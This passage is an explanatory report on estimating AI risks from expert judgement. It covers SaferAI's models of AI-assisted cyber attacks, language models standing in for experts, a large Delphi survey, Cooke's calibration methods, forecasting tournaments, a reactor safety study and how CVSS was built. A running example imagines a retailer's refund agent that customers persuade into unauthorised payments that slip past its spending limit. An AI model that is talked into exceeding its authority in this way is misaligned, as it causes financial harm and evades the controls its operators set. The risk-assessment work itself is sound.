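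3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using past data and a specialist's review.
4. Choose measurements of what an AI system can do. SaferAI used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly damage.

The fifth step also fixes one of the pilot's ambiguities by counting a system as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten.

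In the sixth step, the analyst fits a probability curve to each expert's best guess and range. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Taking all the values for a calculation from one expert avoids mixing different experts' assumptions, and disagreement between experts widens the range of results.

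The curves matter because experts tend to report the most likely value, which can be well below the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the curve runs from 10 to 90 attackers and peaks at 20, the average is 30.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report the results for all nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. This scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to answer 50 questions, giving four numbers for every question, and then do a second round. This can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, which explains why SaferAI used language models for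 the other eight scenarios.

The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while these quantities have no such limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task, as one would expect when people have to imagine systems nobody has used yet.

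SaferAI also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges. An expert who knows that eight colleagues disagree with him might reasonably be less sure. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts made this adjustment and others hardly did. The correlation can't show whether an outlier with a narrow range is the only expert who is right.

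Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. With nine experts, one such mistake can noticeably shift an average. Whoever builds the score may catch it by collecting written reasons.

The models' estimates of yearly damage were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That advice seems right, particularly for the eight scenarios without a human panel.

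### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, to simulate a panel of five invented security specialists, each with a described background and way of working. A prompt instructed the model to analyse the task and then give an estimate with a range. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, which both panels covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. In earlier tests, the language model could distinguish harder Cybench tasks from easier ones using their descriptions, and its estimates moved in the right direction when SaferAI made the attacker more skilled or the defences stronger. It can also answer thousands of questions in the time a human panel needs for a few dozen.

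But for quantities, its estimates were up to 70% below the human ones. Because the factors are multiplied, the two panels' estimates of the total increase in damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, which is unsurprising when one model simulates all five. A second round of estimates made no significant difference. Human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, but the simulated experts did not show this pattern. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for AI that could solve a harder task than for AI that could solve an easier one, although the prompt said that a system able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier one.

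An error in a range can change a conclusion. In two scenarios, the simulated panel implied that AI available in late 2025 *reduced* the damage from attacks. The model's written reasons included the possibility that AI tools could hinder an attacker, but the model had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower the average by themselves. In the example above, narrowing the range from 10–90 attackers to 10–30 cuts the average from 30 to 20, even though the most likely number is still 20.

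All these comparisons take human experts as the standard, and nobody knows how accurate the humans were. In the pilot, the simulated experts' estimates were close to those of one of the two human groups, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the groups differed by more than 30 points on the hardest task. Newer models may well do better. For now, a retailer could reasonably use simulated experts to find ambiguous questions before consulting real experts, and to suggest failure modes that a panel might overlook, but it should not treat answers from five personas as five separate opinions.

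### Splitting a scenario into steps

SaferAI's approach multiplies many small estimates, so their errors multiply too. If an unauthorised payment requires five things to happen in turn, and the experts overestimate each probability by a factor of 1.5, the combined probability will be about 7.6 times too high.

| Step, given that the earlier ones happened | True probability | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
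| A customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid | 4% | 6% |
| The agent is persuaded | 20% | 30% |
| It tries to pay instead of passing the case to a clerk | 50% | 75% |
| The spending limit lets the payment through | 10% | 15% |
| A final automatic check misses it | 25% | 37.5% |
| All five | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,317 |

If each of the five estimates is too high by a factor of 1.5, none of them looks foolish, but their product is too high by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If each error were equally likely to be upwards or downwards, independently of the others, most would cancel. The product would then be wrong by a factor of only 1.5 in ten cases out of sixteen, and by 7.6 in one. But the same people estimate all five steps, and somebody who is too worried about the agent at one step is probably too worried at the next.

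An analyst can also underestimate the total. If five independent factors each have an average 1.5 times their most likely value, as the number of attackers does above, multiplying the most likely values gives a total that is too low by a factor of 7.6.

Splitting a probability into steps still has advantages. Jakub Krys of SaferAI says experts told the organisation that narrower questions were easier to reason about. This makes sense, since a clerk knows how often customers ask for forbidden refunds but has never thought about the product of five probabilities. The steps also show where a safeguard would help most and, when two experts disagree, whether they disagree about the customers or about the spending limit.

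Krys is unsure whether these gains remain once the steps are combined into a total, partly because a list of steps leaves out some routes to harm. An expert who answers the whole question can allow for routes she couldn't name, such as a software update that switches off the limit. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to their models for unlisted routes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity.

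Multiplying the factors also leaves out how they affect each other. A type of attack that becomes more profitable will attract more attackers, and heavy losses will make victims spend more on defence. SaferAI's models don't include either reaction. An expert who estimates total damage might take both into account or forget both, and the analyst couldn't tell which. If a panel agrees on every step but would disagree about the total, its members must disagree about how the steps fit together. Their agreement on the steps is then misleading, because the analyst has settled that question without asking them.

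SaferAI has sensible rules for when to stop splitting an attack into steps. It adds a step only if the attack can't succeed without it, avoids counting the same obstacle twice, and leaves a step whole when there are data on its outcome. The retailer already knows that the old agent attempted a wrongful refund 40 times in 100,000 conversations, so it has little reason to ask experts to estimate the first three steps separately. It could also ask the experts for an overall estimate before showing them the steps. If that estimate differs by a factor of ten from the one calculated from the steps, the experts should find out why before either figure goes into a score.

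### 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise, a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, over the next five years. Between rounds they saw the distribution of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

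For each risk, an expert distributed 100 points over five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For example, a split of 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points gives a 20% probability of catastrophe and, with the levels numbered from 1 to 5, an average severity of 3.45. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Experts filled in the scale twice, once for a future in which organisations take no additional measures against AI risks and once for a future in which they take "pragmatic" ones.

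Without additional measures, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyber attacks. With pragmatic measures these two figures fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

These numbers are very high, and they depend heavily on the definition. A loss of $100 billion is large, but it is a much lower threshold than human extinction or anything near it. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, but one of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths. The scale also has no category for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" stops, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts. The study didn't specify what pragmatic measures would be, so each expert had to imagine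 their own set.

The makeup of the panel is another reason for caution. Experts assessed only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. Some had put themselves forward for the study. People who specialise in a danger may know it best, but they may also have chosen the field because it worried them. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three main concerns across all 24 risks, the ranking differed from the one by severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

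For dangerous capabilities, the study gives an average of 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows only how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. If everyone had made the same mistake, the average would be wrong and the interval would be just as narrow. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

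Readers can't add up the experts' figures to get an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes all came from the same few events, it could be close to 10%. The experts didn't estimate this overlap, which is probably large, since an AI-designed weapon could count under both of the top two risks.

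By late 2030 it will be clear whether some of these catastrophes happened, at least the ones measured in deaths or dollars. If governments take new measures before then, nobody will be able to properly test the forecasts for a world without them. The probabilities cover the whole world over five years and aren't based on a count of systems or runs, so the retailer can't convert any of them into a rate for its refund agent and still needs its own five experts to estimate one.

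## Testing and correcting experts' confidence

The retailer may wait years to learn whether its five experts were right about unauthorised payments. Meanwhile, it can find out how far to trust their ranges by asking them questions whose answers it can look up.

Analysts call these seed questions, and Cooke's classical model depends on them. The analyst must know the answers or learn them soon. The retailer could ask how many refunds its clerks reversed last March, or what share of disputed refunds above $500 involved a forged receipt. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. American laboratories tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and 200 were positive. Analysts told 48 experts the number of samples and asked them how many were positive.

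Suppose an expert answers ten such questions, giving for each a range that she is 90% sure contains the truth, and only five of the ranges contain it. If she were well calibrated, the chance that exactly k ranges contain the truth would be C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. Adding this up for k from zero to five gives a 0.16% chance of five or fewer, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

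| Ranges that contain the truth, out of 10 | Chance that a well-calibrated expert does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 9 | 65% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 6 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.16% |

A ten-question test will catch an expert as overconfident as she is, but it will often miss milder overconfidence. If the retailer rejects anyone with six hits or fewer, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 65% chance of passing. If it rejects anyone with seven hits or fewer, it has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of five well-calibrated experts on a panel.

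The calculation also treats the questions as independent. If five of them depend on how bad last December's fraud wave was, an expert who misjudged that wave gets five misses for one mistake.

### Cooke's two scores

Roger Cooke's model weights experts by two scores. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, call the first "statistical accuracy" because engineers who hear "calibration" tend to think the analyst is adjusting the experts' answers.

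For each seed question, the expert gives three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bins, and over many questions the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst measures the mismatch between the observed shares s and the expected shares p as I = Σ s ln(s/p). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least that large. For N questions, the analyst approximates this probability by comparing 2NI with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

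An expert gets the top score of 1 if the true values for 20 questions fall in the four bins 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. For the expert with five hits out of ten, suppose the true values fell in the bins 2, 3, 2 and 3 times. Then I is 0.53, 2NI is 10.6 and the score is 0.014, or 1.4%. This is milder than 0.16%, partly because the score allows for any kind of mismatch, such as true values that nearly always fall below her middle value. The approximation is also rough with only ten questions.

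An expert can do well on this score by giving very wide ranges. If all ten ranges contain the true value, with five true values above her middle values and five below, she scores 0.55. The second score, information, guards against this by measuring how concentrated her probabilities are, compared with a flat spread over an interval that covers every expert's answers and the true value. Doubling the information score roughly halves the length of the 90% ranges.

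The analyst multiplies the two scores and weights each expert in proportion to the product. Here expert C is the one with five hits out of ten.

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 64% |
| B | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 32% |
| C | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.028 | 4% |

C's ranges are much narrower than A's, but this adds little to her weight because, as Colson and Cooke note, accuracy scores typically vary by a factor of 10,000 within a panel of five, while information scores vary far less. Analysts usually also choose the accuracy cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score, and give no weight to experts below it. If C falls below the cut-off, A gets 67% of the weight and B gets 33%.

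### Evidence from 49 panels

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies that had used the model since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. Some may have failed because their estimates were consistently too high or too low, rather than because their ranges were too narrow, since the test detects both.

To test whether the better experts were just lucky, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average accuracy should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

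Although experts differ in skill, weighting them by performance may not improve the result. Performance weights tend to look good on the questions used to set them. The researchers therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, as measured by accuracy multiplied by information.

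The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, performance weights averaged 0.43 on the held-out questions and equal weights averaged 0.54, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The difference is small, but a company mainly worried about overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights.

The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analyst left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that the tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

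Other researchers have found less benefit. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the model performs on new questions, left out one seed question at a time in 14 early studies. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) used the same approach on 40 studies and, according to Colson and Cooke, found no significant difference.

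Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast for the missing tail becomes 68% heads. Leaving out a head instead gives a forecast of 68% tails, so the weighted forecast looks bad on all ten tosses.

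This is a good argument against that test. But the favourable results come largely from the model's developers, who judge it by its own scores. One outside measure is how close the middle estimate comes to the truth. On this measure, performance weights won 74% of 75 million comparisons in a study led by Justin Eggstaff. Those comparisons reused the questions from 62 studies in different splits, so they provide less evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would.

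### Averaging the experts

How the analyst averages the experts' answers may matter more than how the experts are weighted. Cooke and colleagues compared three point predictions for the seed questions: the plain average of the experts' middle values, the middle value of their combined distribution with equal weights, and the middle value of their combined distribution with performance weights. Errors from the plain average were typically 1.46 times as large as those from the equal-weight distribution and 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted one. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by only about another 12%. On the salmonella question, the plain average was 533, while both combined distributions had middle values close to the true value of 200.

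Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is a worse mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions instead leaves half the probability near each expert's answer.

In Colson and Cooke's results for 33 studies, combined estimates made by averaging the ends of experts' ranges failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 studies. Equal-weight averages of the experts' distributions failed in only one, although most individual experts were badly calibrated. Averaging distributions needs no seed questions, and SaferAI's simulation already does it by picking an expert at random for each calculation. It works best when experts err in different directions, because their disagreement then widens the combined range.

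### Scores that reward honesty

If the retailer wants to reward experts for accuracy, it has to choose the formula carefully. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of an unauthorised payment in the agent's first month. The retailer counts a payment as 1 and no payment as 0, and fines her in proportion to the distance between her forecast and the outcome. If she says 10%, her expected fine is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she says zero, it is 0.10, so she can lower her expected fine by reporting less risk than she believes there is.

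The Brier score squares the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an expert believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when she reports what she believes. In the example, her expected score is 0.09 if she reports honestly and 0.10 if she reports zero, and lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if honest reports give the best expected score.

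The Brier score barely separates forecasts of rare events. If an unauthorised payment happens, an expert who gave it a chance of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.998, and one who gave it one in a million scores 0.999998. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, penalises experts by minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so the same two experts would score 6.9 and 13.8. If no unauthorised payment happens, both experts score almost zero under either rule, so telling them apart takes incidents or a great many forecasts.

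Cooke also objects to adding up Brier scores to measure calibration. Someone who gives every toss of an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although her forecasts were badly off in the first case. The classical model avoids this problem by comparing expected and observed frequencies over the whole set of questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

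No seed question can test experts directly on human extinction, because it has never happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on such risks for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

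Nobody can apply the Brier score to these answers before 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. This gives them a reason to think carefully, but it rewards agreement with other forecasters, who may all be wrong.

The organisers also surveyed the public and found that answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, a factor of 750,000. The versions differed both in whether they asked for percentages or odds and in the example probabilities they showed, so it is unclear which difference mattered more. People who work with small rates every day may be less easily swayed. The retailer can test this by asking its experts some seed questions as percentages and others as counts per 100,000 conversations, without examples in either.

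The tournament's forecasts can be tested on its short-run questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Language models scored well above expectations on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

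The three benchmark misses are weaker evidence than three independent errors would be, because they all came from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. They also don't settle whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth, since someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it kills everyone. But superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and their skill at those questions did not prevent a large error about AI.

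### A reactor study with narrow error bars

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, so it depended almost entirely on models, component data and judgement.

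The study's engineers traced the sequences of failures that could melt a core and estimated the probability of each step. They put the uncertainty in the resulting probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 for a core melt.

Three years later, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the work for the NRC. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* but concluded that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. They were sure that a factor of five was too small for the error bounds, but did not offer a replacement.

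One of their examples concerns the rods that shut a reactor down. The study estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one rod's failure causes the other two to fail 1% of the time, it is one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The retailer would make the same mistake if it treated failures of the agent and of its spending limit as independent.

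The reviewers also objected that the study had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100 without widening the ranges. They did not object to subjective probabilities in themselves, and pointed out that racetrack betting odds are also subjective but match race results remarkably well over time. They worried most about judgements on events that nobody had any experience of.

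In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the accident restored much of the study's reputation. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, explains that the study had correctly identified small leaks of coolant as a major danger, but had not identified the sequence in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed.

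The accident is weaker evidence about the study's estimates. NRC staff had counted 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience with such reactors by the time of the Lewis review. The chance of a core melt in that much operation is about 3% at the study's central estimate and 15% at the top of its range. One early accident suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't prove it, especially because the core melted only partly and the fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. In 2011, three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down after a tsunami, but according to Bartel, the study had analysed only accidents that start inside a plant running at full power.

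Others think the estimate was about right or too high. A 1990 NRC study with 15 more years of data produced similar but somewhat lower risk estimates, and Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, later called the 1975 frequencies "more or less right". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews for the electricity industry, argued that the average was most likely 12 times too high, but also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison with operating experience, cites a milder industry view that the bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so. The critics and most of the defenders agreed that the ranges were too narrow, but disagreed about whether the risk estimate was too high or too low.

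### Wider ranges and training

Widening an overconfident expert's ranges can correct them, but a short test gives only a rough estimate of how much wider they should be. If five of her ten 90% ranges contain the truth, and her errors follow a bell curve, a true hit rate of 50% would mean making the ranges about 2.4 times as wide. But that result is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 22% to 78%, so the right factor could be anything from 1.3 to 5.8.

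Stretching a range also changes the estimate of risk. The fraud specialist's 90% range before launch ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A bell curve fitted to that range on a logarithmic scale has an average of about 1 in 3,800. Stretching the range by a factor of 2.4 on that scale moves its limits to roughly 1 in 2.7 million and 1 in 36, and raises the average to about 1 in 90, even if the curve stops at one payment per conversation. Few people who know the business would believe that average. The company would do better to show the specialist his seed results and ask him to reconsider, or to stretch only the upper end as far as he finds credible. Leaving the range alone is also a problem, because an overconfident prior makes the company slow to learn from its first incidents.

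In training, experts usually answer practice questions, see their results and try again. The retailer can test whether this works by holding back half of its seed questions until afterwards. With only ten questions before and ten after, it would struggle to tell whether training had helped any one expert. If an expert went from five hits to eight, the chance of an improvement at least that large would be about 17% even if the training had no effect. Pooling the results of all five experts would help. The retailer should also compare their information scores before and after, because an expert can learn to score more hits just by giving very wide ranges.

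For a small panel, averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights is the safest default. Performance weights are still worth calculating as a check. If they change the estimated rate by a factor of ten, the retailer's score depends heavily on which experts it trusts, and the retailer can examine their reasons.

### From seed questions to rare harms

All these tests assume that an expert who judges her uncertainty well on seed questions also does so on the target question. Cooke's evidence supports this for similar questions. Tests on target questions themselves are scarce because, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, the quantities experts are hired to estimate rarely become known.

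Experts' confidence is harder to calibrate for AI harms. A fraud specialist has seen thousands of forged receipts and learned which of his hunches were right, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on how a new agent fails. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. They leave open whether superforecasters can estimate how much a language model helps an attacker with a given step, though the tournament results give some reason to doubt it.

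The retailer can reduce the extrapolation from seed questions to the target by choosing seed questions close to it. It could ask how many wrongful refunds the agent attempted in staged conversations whose results the experts haven't seen, or how many attempts the spending limit will block in the first month. These questions concern the same agent and the same kind of failure, and the retailer can get the answers quickly. It could also ask each expert ten questions about human clerks and ten about agents. If the experts who do well on the clerk questions do no better than the rest on the agent questions, clerk questions are a poor basis for weighting experts' judgements about agents.

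Some test questions should also have very small rates as answers, because an expert who is good at judging whether 5% or 10% of receipts are forged may be very bad at distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

Even close seed questions are a weak test of the extreme end of an expert's range. The retailer needs about 60 questions without a miss to confirm that the truth exceeds her 95% upper limits no more than one time in twenty, and about 3,000 to confirm that it exceeds her 99.9% limits no more than one time in a thousand.

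## Turning expert judgements into a point scale: how CVSS was built

The retailer's five experts can estimate the rate of unauthorised payments for one agent, but if the company wants to run 40 agents with different powers, it can't convene the panel for each one. With a point scale, an employee could answer a few questions about an agent and add up the points. Somebody first has to decide how many points each answer is worth, with no incidents to base the decision on.

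Suppose the form has four yes-or-no questions: Can the agent pay without a clerk's approval? Does it lack a spending limit? Can anyone on the internet talk to it? Does it read documents that customers upload? The simplest option is to weight the questions equally, with one point for every yes.

The company could also ask the panel for weights, preferably by asking how much each yes would multiply the incident rate. This is better than asking "How important is the spending limit?", because the answer to that depends on what the experts compare it with. Suppose the panel says ten times for a missing limit and three times for public access. Because points are added while these factors multiply, the points should be proportional to the factors' logarithms, which gives about two points and one point. Each point then stands for roughly a threefold increase in the incident rate, so the company can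 later check the scale's calibration as well as its ranking. The scale assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the other answers are, but in practice a missing limit matters less if a clerk has to approve every payment.

The last option, which the maintainers of CVSS chose, is to fit the weights to rankings. The experts rank whole agents by risk, and an analyst looks for weights that reproduce their order. If they rank an agent whose only risk factor is a missing spending limit above one whose only risk factor is public access, the missing limit must get more points. The experts never have to state a weight, but their rankings don't show how much riskier one agent is than another.

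### Why equal weights do so well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that simple weights often predict nearly as well as weights fitted to outcomes, and sometimes better. In one of his examples, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year marks from ten measures such as test results.

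| Method of prediction | Correlation with the actual marks |
|---|---|
| The students' own judgement | 0.33 |
| Weights fitted to each student's predictions | 0.50 |
| Random weights that point in the right direction | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to real marks, tested on new cases | 0.57 |

A formula that imitated a student's judgements predicted better than the student because it always treated the same information the same way. Formulas with random weights did just as well, so the improvement came from consistency and not from the students' knowledge of the right weights. Fitted weights did slightly worse than equal weights on new cases because they had partly adapted to chance patterns in the old ones.

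Different weightings of the same inputs usually produce similar scores. If two inputs have the same spread and a correlation of r, a score that weights them three to one has a correlation of 4(1 + r)/√((2 + 2r)(10 + 6r)) with a score that weights them equally. That correlation is 0.96 when r is 0.5, 0.89 when r is 0, and 0.76 when r is −0.5.

Equal weights work only if the builder knows whether each input raises or lowers risk, and that direction stays the same whatever the other inputs are. If the builder codes one of two equally important inputs backwards, the resulting score has no correlation with the correct one. The inputs also need comparable scales, since a refund limit in dollars would far outweigh three yes-or-no answers. Finally, the inputs have to matter, and choosing them takes expertise.

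The retailer's form doesn't meet one of these conditions. An agent without access to the payment system can't make an unauthorised payment, however easy it is to trick, but it would still get points for public access and uploaded documents. The company should ask about payment access first and give agents without it a zero. Equal weights also lose their advantage if one input is far more important than the rest. Dawes measured correlation, so his results concern discrimination, not calibration.

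### The version 3 formula

CVSS belongs to FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, and a group of volunteers maintains it. In version 3, an analyst describes a flaw with eight inputs. Four cover how easy the flaw is to exploit, including whether an attacker can reach it over the internet. Three cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the last, called scope, is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The eight inputs have 2,592 possible combinations of values.

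*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group produced the formula in 2014 and 2015. Members recorded the eight inputs for each of a set of real vulnerabilities and used their own judgement to place each vulnerability in one of five severity levels. Each level had a target range of scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for "high". The group then hired mathematicians to find a formula that would put the vulnerabilities in their target ranges, and checked the formula's results on some combinations of inputs that the mathematicians had not used.

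If the damage stays within one component, the formula is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for some and 0.56 for total loss.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.
- Score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

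The most common combination of ratings in the US National Vulnerability Database describes a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet, without a login or help from a user, and that causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, or "critical". If a user has to click on something first, the last factor drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score becomes 8.8, or "high".

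FIRST has not explained why user interaction is worth 0.62, or why the version for damage that spreads contains a term raised to the 15th power. Presumably these numbers just made the formula fit. The mathematicians still couldn't get every flaw's score into its range, so the group accepted errors of up to 0.5 points. It measured errors from the edge of the range, so a "high" flaw that scores 9.3 is off by 0.4, and one that scores 7.1 has no error. The group didn't publish the original judgements, so outsiders couldn't repeat the exercise.

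### Twelve experts and 66 combinations

Mell and colleagues tested the formula for NIST, the US standards agency. They chose the 66 most common combinations, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities scored with version 3.1 in the national database. Twelve members of the CVSS group then ranked them. A program showed each expert two combinations at a time, and the expert judged one to be more severe, one to be much more severe, or the two to be equal. The task took 3.5 hours on average.

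On average, any two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of pairs and opposite answers for 14.4%. One expert had ranked everything backwards, which was noticed only because his or her answers conflicted with the others' 82% of the time. Another expert finished in 43 minutes and offered to try again. The second attempt took 48 minutes and differed from the first on 28% of pairs.

Mell and colleagues combined the twelve rankings by vote. If one expert thought X was worse than Y and another thought the opposite, the two votes became one vote for "equal". So four votes for X, four for Y and two for "equal" became six for "equal". The voting produced 16 groups of combinations, ordered by severity.

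The experts had given no scores, so the researchers looked for the set of scores that followed this order and was closest to the real CVSS scores. Suppose the experts judged three combinations equal, and CVSS gives them 7.2, 7.5 and 7.5. The closest equal scores are 7.5 for all three, so CVSS is off by 0.3 on the first and exact on the other two. Across all 66 combinations, CVSS was off by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one combination was in the wrong severity level, with a score of 6.8 instead of 7.2.

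This is good evidence that the formula matches its maintainers' combined opinion about the order of common flaws, but much weaker evidence about the gaps between scores. If the formula squared every score and divided the result by ten, 9.0 would become 8.1 and 5.0 would become 2.5. The order would stay the same, the closest matching scores would mostly shift with the formula's scores, and the measured distance would still be small.

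The experts also maintain CVSS and knew its scores well. The researchers told them to use their own opinion, but it is hard to forget that a certain kind of flaw usually gets a 9.8. A panel of outsiders might have agreed less with the formula.

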